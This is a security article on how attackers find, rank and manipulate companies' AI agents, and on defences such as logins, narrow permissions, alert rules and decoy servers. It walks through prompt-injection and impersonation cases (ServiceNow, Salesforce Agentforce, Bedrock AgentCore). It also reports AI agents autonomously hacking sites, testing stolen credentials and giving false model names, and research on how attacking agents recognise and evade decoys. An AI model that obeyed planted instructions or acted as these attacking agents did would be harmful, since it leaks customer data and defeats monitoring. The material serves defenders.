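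Weak logins make a target easier to attack. Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) describes a small group, or possibly one person, who used commercial AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls in five weeks by exploiting simple passwords and single-factor authentication. Those were conventional systems, but an attacker looking for easy access would have the same reason to prefer an agent with a weak login.

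Poor monitoring lets an attacker make more attempts. Zenity reports that many agent platforms still offer limited monitoring, and that administrators can't easily see what people do with an agent or even which agents exist.

### A ServiceNow agent that could create administrators

In October 2025 Aaron Costello of AppOmni reported a flaw that let an outsider use a company's ServiceNow agents in the name of any employee. ServiceNow had added connections that let outside programs communicate with its agents, and these used the same secret at every customer. Anyone who had the secret could impersonate an employee by giving only that employee's email address, without the company's normal login or a second proof of identity.

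The impersonation alone was of limited use because the replies went to an address the attacker didn't control. It became serious because ServiceNow gave every customer that installed its agent software an example agent with a tool that could create records in any table of the customer's system. Costello impersonated an administrator and had the agent create a new account with full administrator rights.

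An approval step offers little protection if the attacker can give the approval. The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but it asked the person Costello was impersonating, so Costello could approve the change without seeing the question.

The example agent also had the same identifier at every company, so an attacker who had studied one copy would have had little left to learn about the others. AppOmni found that any active agent could run this way if the impersonated user had the necessary permissions, even if the company had never made the agent available in a chat channel.

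A week after AppOmni reported the flaw, ServiceNow fixed it by replacing the shared credentials and removing the example agent. The Hacker News (2026) reports that ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts, gave patches to customers who run their own, and had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. GCVE, a database of software vulnerabilities, classifies it as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". Costello warns that the fix doesn't cover equally powerful agents that customers may have built themselves. AppOmni sells a product for monitoring such agents, but ServiceNow confirmed the flaw and credited Costello with finding it.

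### A Salesforce agent that read a public form

Attackers can also reach an agent that only employees use. The Hacker News (2025) reports that in July 2025 Noma Security found a way to do this in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. It affected companies that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns form entries on a company's website into sales leads.

An outsider could write instructions in the form, and they would have no effect until an employee asked the agent about that lead. The agent would then read them and could send customer data to an outside server. SC Media's *New Salesforce AI agent vulnerability enables data compromise* lists email addresses, information about prospective sales and historical records among the data at risk. According to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, Noma thought sales and marketing teams that regularly used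 agents to process outside leads were particularly exposed.

The programmer Simon Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, calls this a classic case of the "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Salesforce removed the last of these with patches that stop Agentforce agents from sending output to web addresses outside a trusted list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* adds that Salesforce also secured an expired domain that attackers could have used.

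The fix doesn't prevent someone from planting instructions in the form, because the form has to keep accepting text from strangers. The fix makes the agent much less useful for stealing data, but it would offer less protection for an agent that could also delete records or issue refunds.

Costello and Noma demonstrated what an attacker could have done. Neither case shows that a criminal would have picked these agents over others.

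### Finance, HR and support agents compared

The table applies the same factors to typical agents in three departments. Its entries are inferences from the work these departments do, and a particular company's agents may differ.

| | Finance | HR | Customer support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach | Payments and bank details | Salaries, home addresses and identity documents | Customer records, orders and refunds |
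| Hard to undo | Sending a payment | Disclosing personal data | Disclosing customer records |
| Untrusted input | Invoices and supplier emails | CVs and job applications | Messages from anyone |
| Way out | The payment itself, or email | Email to applicants | The reply to the customer |
| Login | Usually staff only | Usually staff only | Often none |
| Monitoring | Often payment approvals and account checks | Varies | Strange messages are common, so an attack may not stand out |

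A finance agent offers the largest single prize, but a company may require a person to approve each payment, and its accountants may notice a missing sum. An HR agent holds data that criminals can use for identity fraud and blackmail, but turning that data into money takes more work.

Attackers gain less per victim from a support agent, but it is the easiest agent to reach and often connects a public chat window to customer records. The exposed MCP server similarly let anyone query a company's customer records. Support agents also have to reply to strangers, so companies can't simply stop them from sending information out.

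### A ranking that defenders can use

A company can turn these comparisons into a rough score for each agent:

score = chance of reaching the agent × chance of manipulating it once reached × loss if the attack succeeds − attacker's cost

The company's loss is used here as a proxy for the attacker's gain, though the two can differ widely. A leak of staff records may cost a company heavy legal fees even if the records sell for little. A company that only wants to estimate its own expected loss can leave out the attacker's cost. Including it gives a rough idea of whether the attack would be worthwhile for the attacker.

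Take an invented company with three agents. The support agent answers anyone on the website and can look up any customer. The HR agent reads job applications that a recruitment agency has already screened, and the finance agent reads invoices from approved suppliers. All the numbers are invented too:

| Agent | Chance of reaching it | Chance of manipulating it | Loss | Attacker's cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
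| Support | 90% | 20% | $100,000 | $500 | $17,500 |
| HR | 20% | 30% | $150,000 | $1,000 | $8,000 |
| Finance | 5% | 30% | $400,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |

The support agent comes first although a successful attack on it would do the least damage. The next table shows what happens when the company changes one of its agents:

| Change | Support | HR | Finance | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $17,500 | $8,000 | $4,000 | Support |
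| Support agent requires a login (chance of reaching it falls to 10%, attacker's cost rises to $1,000) | $1,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | HR |
| Support agent can open only the current customer's record (loss falls to $10,000) | $1,300 | $8,000 | $4,000 | HR |
| Both of these changes | −$800 | $8,000 | $4,000 | HR |
| Finance agent starts reading invoices from any sender (chance of reaching it rises to 50%) | $17,500 | $8,000 | $58,000 | Finance |

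Adding a login and cutting permissions lower the support agent's score by almost the same amount, but a login flaw like ServiceNow's would raise the score back to about $17,500. Narrower permissions would keep it at $1,300 even if anyone could use the agent, as long as the database enforced those permissions and the attacker couldn't impersonate other customers. A login also doesn't stop instructions that arrive through a form, as in the Salesforce case.

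The last row shows that a small convenience can reverse the ranking. The finance agent scores higher than the support agent once an attacker's chance of reaching it exceeds about 16 percent. A company that doesn't know whether that chance is 5 or 20 percent can't tell which agent to protect first. Finding out who can send the finance agent an invoice would help the company more than refining its estimate of the loss.

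### How known attackers have chosen

One attacker's AI agent accidentally put its operator's files on the internet, leaving an unusually direct record of how it ranked targets. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered a session from May 2026 in which the agent, running on a DeepSeek model, chose its own targets.

The agent began with Langflow, a platform for building AI applications. A search found 84 installations. The agent identified one vulnerable version but could not break in because the necessary settings were missing, and it judged Langflow too small to be worth more effort. It then compared ten product families by the number of exposed installations, the severity of known flaws and the popularity of published attack code.

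The agent settled on n8n, an automation platform with 647,017 exposed instances worldwide, 25,209 of them in China. It sampled about 100 of the instances in China, contacted roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The attack required a public form that accepted files without a login, but every form the agent found required a login, so it failed again.

The agent therefore ranked AI platforms by how many installations it might be able to break into. Nothing in the session suggests that it considered what data the agents built on those platforms could reach. Its operator also attacked other systems by hand, and all the break-ins Unit 42 confirmed came from those manual attacks. The operator returned to one Malaysian government body over several days, so some victims evidently mattered more than others.

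Criminals seeking money have chosen targets by type of business. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre Fagerland, 2026) examined exposed control panels for Cairn, an open-source platform that coordinates AI agents and is used by some attackers for hacking. One group's instructions described its targets as real shopping sites in four countries, with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million. An automated test had already confirmed that each site accepted orders.

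Another operator targeted payment companies directly. Its AI agents breached three payment processors and stole 737,793 card numbers, according to SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026). ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) reports that the operator had pointed one of the agents at 26 payment and affiliate companies.

In all these attacks, the attackers used AI agents as tools against shops and payment processors, which were conventional targets. A criminal who prefers payment processors to other businesses would probably also prefer an agent that can make payments to one that answers questions about holidays, but nobody has published a case of an attacker making that choice.

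### When attackers can try everyone

Ranking targets takes effort, and attackers may not bother if each attempt costs only a few dollars. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used AI agents to do almost all the work of breaking into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. Fagerland watched the campaign through the hacker's exposed Cairn panels.

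Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), which also carries the Reuters report, says the hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. The agents tried more than 1,200 sites in about three weeks, and a successful break-in typically took around 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the models cost about $5,000, or $50 per success. That works out to roughly $4 per attempt, with about one success in every twelve attempts.

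At $4 an attempt, every agent in the invented company becomes worth attacking. The attacker's return on the support agent with both a login and narrow permissions rises from −$800 to $196. The three agents still rank in the same order, but their rank no longer determines which ones get attacked. The $4 figure comes from attacks on websites, though, and manipulating an agent could cost more or less.

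Other campaigns have been similarly cheap. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) describes one that the security company Gambit investigated. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that it compromised 27 organisations in more than 100 attacks, while Reuters reports 25 organisations. According to ThreatRoundup, the payment-processor attacks cost about $3 per target.

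Attackers still selected their targets even when attacks were cheap. The group with the list of shopping sites appears to be the one in the Reuters report, so its 1,200 targets had already passed a filter for country, traffic and a working checkout. A program can apply such a filter to thousands of sites at almost no cost. When attacks are cheap, attackers don't need to compare individual targets closely, but they still have a reason to exclude those that are unlikely to be profitable.

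Attackers can also work out how to attack one product and then try every copy of it. GreyNoise describes a group that built a laboratory copy of PaperCut, a print-management system, and practised breaking into it. The group then used hundreds of AI agents to compromise at least 440 real installations. Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, found a list of about 170,000 web addresses on another group's server.

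ServiceNow's flaw would have suited this approach because the secret and the example agent were the same everywhere. But agents that companies build themselves each have their own tools and rules, so an attacker who wants to manipulate thousands of them has to tailor each attack, have AI do it, or accept a lower success rate.

### The work after a break-in

A successful break-in doesn't necessarily give the attacker anything valuable. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took from the 100 companies. The household-appliance maker SharkNinja told Reuters that the affected site held only product support information, and the farm-equipment maker Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive data. Fagerland thinks the group wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems that it could make money from later. Someone would still have to work out which break-ins led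 to anything valuable, so some of the ranking of targets may happen after the attack.

Attacks with a more specific purpose can take a lot of human direction. Check Point Research (2026) describes an operator who broke into nine Mexican government agencies and reached tax, vehicle and patient records. The operator wrote 1,088 prompts, about 120 per agency, which led the AI to run 5,317 commands. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports a much smaller campaign than the one against shopping sites. The attackers gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations, compared with about one in twelve targets in the larger campaign. The two groups may have counted success differently, and it isn't clear whether more careful selection explains the gap.

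Stolen card numbers vary in value. About 54 percent of the 737,793 cards had not expired, and a quarter came with their security codes. SOCRadar had not seen any of them for sale, but the thieves had arranged the data in a format that card sellers use. SOCRadar believes with medium confidence that AI agents extracted the data.

AI is taking over some of this later work too. Cisco Talos found that the group with the 170,000 addresses had automated tasks it carried out after breaking in. Card data suits automation because every card has the same fields and criminals already know how to sell it. Diverting a supplier's payments through a finance agent is harder to automate, since the attacker has to understand how the company approves invoices and avoid alerting the supplier. An attacker planning such fraud still has reason to choose targets carefully, while one collecting card numbers or customer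 records can try every agent within reach. A company can therefore justify protecting an agent that scores low in its ranking later than the others, but not leaving it open.

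## Defences: less exposure, detection and decoys

When an attempt costs only a few dollars, attackers can try every agent they can reach. A company therefore benefits most from exposing fewer agents and limiting what an attacker gains by reaching one.

### Reducing what attackers can find and use

The defences below follow the order in which an attacker meets them:

| Defence | Step it hinders | What it doesn't stop |
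|---|---|---|
| Inventory of the company's own agents | Discovery, once the company closes forgotten agents | Searches for the agents that remain |
| Private network binding | Discovery | Instructions that arrive by email, form or document |
| Login before tool lists and model lists | Fingerprinting and capability mapping | Stolen logins and dishonest users |
| Less predictable names | Discovery by guessing | Discovery through published links |
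| Permissions limited to the current user | Target ranking, because the agent is worth less | Impersonation of another user |
| Back-end checks | None, but they make the attacker's findings less useful | Misuse that stays within the rules |

A company first needs an inventory of its agents because it can't close one it doesn't know about. Administrators can list the agents on a platform such as Copilot Studio, but an employee's agent on a personal cloud account won't appear there. Expense claims for payments to model providers or the public search services that attackers use may reveal it. For each agent, the company needs to know who owns it, who can reach it, which tools it has and whose account those tools use.

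Private network binding makes a server accept connections only from its own machine or a private network. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* notes that MCP servers are generally meant to run that way. Staff who work elsewhere can log in to OpenClaw through Tailscale, which links approved devices in a private network.

Even a short exposure is risky, so a developer who opens a server for an afternoon's testing can't safely put off adding a login. Lenhard reports that the first malicious request reached Vectoral's decoys within five hours. Amazon Web Services (AWS) found that the median time for an attack on AI software to reach a new decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, and the fastest attack took 87 seconds, according to 林 (2026), in *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令*.

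A login in front of the model list would have blocked most of the traffic in a recent study. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoy Ollama servers for 84 days and recorded 290,887 interactions. About 79 percent were only requests for information about the models or the software version. Ollama has no login of its own, so operators have to add one with a gateway or proxy. An MCP server can also put its tool list behind a login. Safe defaults help, as with Microsoft's change to Copilot Studio, but builders can undo them.

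The login also has to come before any informative error message. Strangers could tell from Copilot Studio's replies that an agent existed even when they couldn't chat with it. A server can avoid this by giving the same reply for a missing agent and a protected one.

Longer random names make guessing impractical but don't protect an agent once someone has published a link to it. Leaving "mcp" out of a server's name keeps the server out of the simplest searches of certificate logs, though the logs still contain the name.

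An agent's permissions determine what an attacker can do after reaching it. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) describes an attack by Zenity Labs on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for company agents. The researchers tricked one public agent into revealing its temporary cloud credentials. The platform's default role let anyone holding those credentials read, change and delete every other agent in the same account and region, so even an agent that only answered questions about opening hours would have been a valuable target.

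An agent that works for a signed-in customer can use that customer's permissions. An agent that serves anonymous visitors has no customer account to use, so it needs a service account limited to what any anonymous visitor should be able to do.

Back-end checks enforce a company's rules in ordinary code, whatever the model sends. In the bicycle retailer's case, the refund server would reject any refund over £200 without a valid manager's code. In Amit's example, the booking server would itself look up the payment. These checks can't help if the rules are too generous or the attacker has a real manager's code.

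### Detecting probes

GreyNoise recommends alerts for rapid requests to many models and for the trivial questions its sensors recorded. An application usually needs only a few models, so a caller who tries thirty in a minute is unlikely to be a legitimate user. A request for a model that the server has never offered is also suspicious. OpenClaw suggests rate-limiting the addresses that scanners use to find gateways.

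Alerts based on request volume catch only the most active addresses. In the trial by Elzer and colleagues, the busiest address sent one decoy more than 63,000 requests, but a typical address sent only two or three. About 65 percent of addresses contacted just one of the four decoys, so a list of addresses seen at one decoy would have missed many visitors to the others.

Scanners also vary what they send. The same decoys received 31,639 arithmetic questions, in 2,674 different versions, through Ollama's main text-generation function. Of 1,536 requests to write something backwards, all but five were unique. A filter has to recognise the type of question, because a list of exact phrases soon goes out of date. Counting requests by the visitor's stated name doesn't work either. The credential thief that hrbrmstr observed used between 43 and 473 forged browser and crawler names in each run, which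 made one scan look like many unrelated visitors.

Inside a conversation, the warning signs are repeated questions about tools, requests for the exact details a tool needs, and a series of borderline requests that seem designed to find out what the agent refuses, although a single such question is very weak evidence of reconnaissance.

### Why "what can you do?" makes a poor alarm

Suppose a public support agent has 100,000 conversations a month and 50 of them are with attackers. Suppose also that 80 percent of the attackers ask what the agent can do, compared with 3 percent of customers. All these numbers are invented. The share of alerts that come from attackers is:

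attackers flagged ÷ (attackers flagged + customers flagged) = 40 ÷ (40 + 2,999) = 1.3%

The company would get about 75 false alarms for every real one, even though the alert catches most attackers and ignores 97 percent of customers, because the other 3 percent of customers far outnumber the attackers. Even with ten times as many attackers, only about 12 percent of the alerts would be correct.

A narrower rule does better. It might require someone to ask for tool names, the details those tools need and the agent's refusal rules, all in one conversation. Assume that 40 percent of attackers do this and 0.02 percent of customers:

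| Alert rule | Attackers flagged | Customers flagged | Share of alerts that are correct | Time to review at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any question about what the agent can do | 40 of 50 | 2,999 | 1.3% | 253 hours |
| All three kinds of question | 20 of 50 | 20 | 50% | Just over 3 hours |

The narrower rule makes the work manageable but misses 30 of the 50 attackers, and others could escape it by spreading their questions over several conversations. A company could still use the broader rule to trigger an automatic response, such as requiring a login before the agent's next tool call. This would inconvenience a few customers but take up no analyst's time.

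### The dispute over concealment

A company also has to decide how fully its agent should answer such questions. One reason to answer openly is that customers may want to know, for example, whether the agent can cancel an order or will pass on medical details. An agent that refuses to answer is less useful, and one instructed to deny its abilities misleads people.

Secrecy is also easily lost, because anyone who gets an agent to repeat its tool descriptions can publish them. OpenClaw's *Discovery (AML.TA0008)* rates the remaining risk as low when attackers ask an agent what tools it has, because "tools are generally documented". A company that relies on secrecy may put off fixing its permissions, which leaves it with little protection after a leak.

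An agent that reveals needless detail saves attackers work. Akamai concedes that questions about an assistant's abilities may be reasonable requests for transparency, but argues that the answers together give an attacker a map. It found that assistants often shared more than the user needed. It helps a customer to know that an agent can arrange refunds, but not to know the refund tool's internal name or the format of a payment record. Removing such details has little downside for the company, and even temporary secrecy may send an attacker to an easier target.

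The experiment by Xie and colleagues supports both sides. Knowing an agent's internal prompt made attacks far more successful, but a related public version helped about as much as the exact one. So a company can't restore secrecy after a leak by rewording a few instructions.

OpenClaw's argument is weaker for private agents. OpenClaw is open source, so an attacker can read about its standard tools without asking the agent. A retailer's refund tool has no public documentation, so the agent's answer may be the attacker's only source of information about it.

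An agent can meet much of what both sides want by describing its services without revealing how they work. It can tell customers that it handles refunds and that large ones need approval, without naming its tools or showing raw error messages. OpenClaw suggests that operators consider controls on which tools are visible, and it also suggests varying response times to make AI-run accounts harder to recognise. Like disguising the model, these measures help only until attackers adapt.

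It is unclear how much concealment delays an attacker, who can automate the questioning and may need almost no extra effort to ask a few more questions. Concealment is worthwhile where it is free and doesn't mislead users, but a company shouldn't treat it as a reason to allow wider permissions.

### Field trials of decoys

Decoys have no customers, so ordinary use doesn't set off false alarms. But Elzer and colleagues point out that research scanners still visit decoys. An alert is therefore most useful when a visitor runs commands or uses stolen credentials.

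MCP decoys have become more informative as attackers have taken an interest in them. GreyNoise's trial in autumn 2025 recorded no attacks aimed at MCP. mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) noted that the trial left out one plausible lure, MCP server code published on GitHub.

OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises a later trial, in which researchers ran an MCP decoy that required no login from May to July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached it and 596 used the protocol, but only 24 exploited it. Those 24 ran 628 shell commands, read files 255 times and looked up secrets 248 times. Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July. Alerting only on exploitation, rather than on every contact, would have cut the number of suspects from about 1,000 to 24.

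AWS has described an attack on its decoy, which posed as an MCP server with tools that appeared to run commands and return cloud credentials. Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, reports that the attacker was an AI agent, which asked for the tool list and picked out the credential tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions. The agent tested the fake credentials within ten seconds. In 12.7 minutes it took 94 actions, including mapping storage, user accounts and other cloud services. 林 adds that it tried five ways of moving the test data, switching whenever one failed.

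This is clear evidence of an attacking agent using a tool list to choose its next step, but it is one striking case that AWS picked from a network of tens of thousands of decoys. The wider figures show a trend, but not how many visitors behave this way. Boero (2026), in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*, reports that attempted attacks on AI systems rose about 800 percent over six months. The number of times they set off AWS's decoys grew from about 689,000 to 6.2 million, though a few busy attackers could inflate that count.

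Companies can also put decoys inside their own systems. *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* proposes adding a fake server to the list of MCP servers in a developer's agent settings. An intruder who reads the list and tries the server sets off an alert. The developer has to make sure their own agent never connects to it. HoneyMCP, an open-source add-on, puts decoy tools alongside the real ones in a working MCP server and raises an alert when anyone calls a decoy. This protects a real server, but a company's own model might call a decoy by mistake, which would bring back some of the false alarms.

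### Shibboleth: fingerprinting the attacker

A decoy can also identify the software that attacks it. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, November 2026) describes decoy services that an attacking agent can only get past by supplying certain information. The agent's answers are used to identify its model and harness, but not the person behind it. A defender could use this method to see which attacks rely on the same software, and to test defences against that software.

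One of the decoys is an MCP server that appears to hold credentials for electricity substations. An attacking agent has to get through three stages:

1. The server refuses to open a session until the agent names its model. It also rejects placeholders and the names of old models that agents often give instead of their own.
2. The agent asks for the credentials. The server replies that it first needs several short pieces of writing, such as a log entry and a risk assessment.
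3. Once the agent has written them, the server releases fake credentials.

The defender then has both a declared name and a sample of the model's writing. Agents often declare several names, so the researchers take the first one that isn't on their list of common false names. This rule was right in 89 percent of runs, compared with 76 percent for taking the first name. If that leaves no name, they compare short sequences of letters in the agent's writing with samples from known models and choose the closest model.

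The best request is one that different agents answer differently. Pasquini and colleagues measure this with the total variation distance between two agents' answers. It is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities that each agent gives each possible answer:

TV(A, B) = ½ × Σ |P(answer from A) − P(answer from B)|

A distance of 0 means that both agents answer in the same way, and 1 means that their answers never overlap. The score for a request is the average distance over all pairs of agents. Suppose a request asks for a log entry and the defender looks only at its first word. These probabilities are invented:

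| First word | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Scheduled" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| "Routine" | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| "Approved" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For A and B, the differences are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 1.2, so the distance is half of that, or 0.6. The distance is 0.1 for A and C, and 0.5 for B and C. The average of the three distances is 0.4.

If two agents are equally likely, the best guess from a single answer is right with probability (1 + TV) ÷ 2. This probability is 80 percent for A and B but only 55 percent for A and C, barely better than a coin toss. A request with a reasonable average can therefore leave some pairs almost impossible to tell apart from one answer.

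The researchers couldn't calculate this score for real prose, which has too many possible answers. So they had AI agents attack each decoy and used another model to sort the resulting records by attacker. They used the results and interviews with the attacking agents to design the next version of the decoy.

### How well Shibboleth works

The method identified the right one of 15 models about 90 percent of the time on average. It did almost as well when the attacker used a harness, or had a goal, that was missing from the writing samples. Most of the success came from the names that agents declared:

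| Test | Declared name | Writing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models, MCP decoy | 88% | 36–45% | 90–91% |
| 15 models, A2A decoy | 90% | 51–54% | 92% |
| Six models, no instruction to lie | 95% | 81% | 100% |
| The same six models, told to give a false name | 8% | 77% | 8%, or 79% with a changed rule |

Writing alone was much better than guessing, which would be right about 7 percent of the time, but far from reliable across 15 models.

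The researchers built a decoy that identifies the harness without asking the agent about itself. It displays three fake credentials in different formats. Some harnesses hide part of a credential before the model sees it, so the form in which the agent sends it back helps reveal the harness. The decoy also delays one reply for 150 seconds to see when the harness stops waiting, and records whether the agent's requests arrive together or one at a time. It identified the correct harness out of four in 92 percent of runs, but about half of those identifications relied on weaker clues that the model could also have produced. The researchers tested Claude Code with only one model, Claude-Opus-5, so the Claude Code result can't fully separate the harness's effects from the model's.

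In a comparison with five models, the required field in the protocol obtained the true name in 14 of 15 runs, while prompt injections that simply asked for it obtained it in none of 30. Every agent that received an injection recognised it as one.

An attacker who knows about Shibboleth can tell the agent to give a false model name. When the researchers gave six models a false name to use, the models used it in 92 percent of runs. The accuracy of identification by declared name fell from 95 to 8 percent, but accuracy by writing fell only from 81 to 77 percent. The researchers then changed the rule to accept a declared name only if they had writing samples for that model, and to rely on the writing otherwise. This raised the combined accuracy from 8 to 79 percent.

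The recovery depends on which false name the attacker uses. The changed rule rejected all three false names because they belonged to models outside the researchers' collection, but it would accept the name of a model inside it. A defender could compare every declared name with the writing, but would then depend more on the weaker method. An attacker could also have a second model reword the text, which the researchers didn't test. They tested only one kind of attack, and the classifier already had samples from every model, harness and task in the test.

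A small deployment on the internet has recorded real attack attempts. In one, the decoy identified DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness, neither of which was in the laboratory tests. A decoy can identify a model that nobody has studied by recording its declared name. Pasquini and colleagues describe such findings as sparse so far.

### Attackers that recognise decoys

Attackers can learn to recognise decoys. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested an AI attacker on networks that mixed real services with decoys. The attacker identified 19 percent of the decoys with an ordinary prompt, and 97 percent with a prompt that explained known signs of a decoy and how to interpret them. It wrongly suspected the real service of being a decoy in 0.7 percent of cases.

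The attacker saw nearly the same evidence in both versions, and the added explanation caused the rise in recognition. The effect was largest for decoys imitating industrial equipment, where recognition rose from 11 to 97 percent. With the ordinary prompt, the models already recognised about two-thirds of the decoys imitating SSH, a common way of logging in to servers remotely.

This was close to a best case for the attacker. The decoys were well-known open-source programs with published weaknesses, and the prompt contained clues specific to them. A decoy that a company builds itself has no published list of signs. The low rate of false suspicion was also measured on only one real service. A cautious attacker might reject many more real servers on the internet, where many behave oddly.

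Real attackers already check for decoys, though not always well. The thief that hrbrmstr recorded began each run with a request meant to detect planted credentials, but still took the fake ones.

Pasquini and colleagues call deception "a depreciating asset" because attackers learn about it from each use. They respond by having AI agents keep designing and testing new decoys. That could keep the method useful, although attackers can buy access to many of the same models and practise on the published code. Decoys also need updates and isolation, like any other exposed software. Cordeiro and colleagues showed that an attacker who recognised one of these programs could disable it, or falsify what another displayed.

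A decoy can also be useful without fooling the attacker for long. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an experiment with 130 professional security testers, where those told that decoys might be present made less progress even when they couldn't identify them. AI attackers can get stuck too. In the *Rouxii* tests, PentestGPT, an existing AI attack program that had no information about decoys, reached a verdict on only 38 percent of the decoys it faced.

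Some defenders try to waste the attacker's time. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* tested nine kinds of trap, including misleading documents and false leads, against seven models in AWS environments. Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports that the traps reduced successful attacks by up to 91 percent and made each success 23 times as expensive. Tracebit sells decoys, so it has a commercial interest in these results, and the *Rouxii* results suggest that an attacker who expected the traps might lose much less time to them. But if the 23-fold increase held, an attack that normally costs $50 per success would cost $1,150, enough to make many low-value agents unprofitable to attack.
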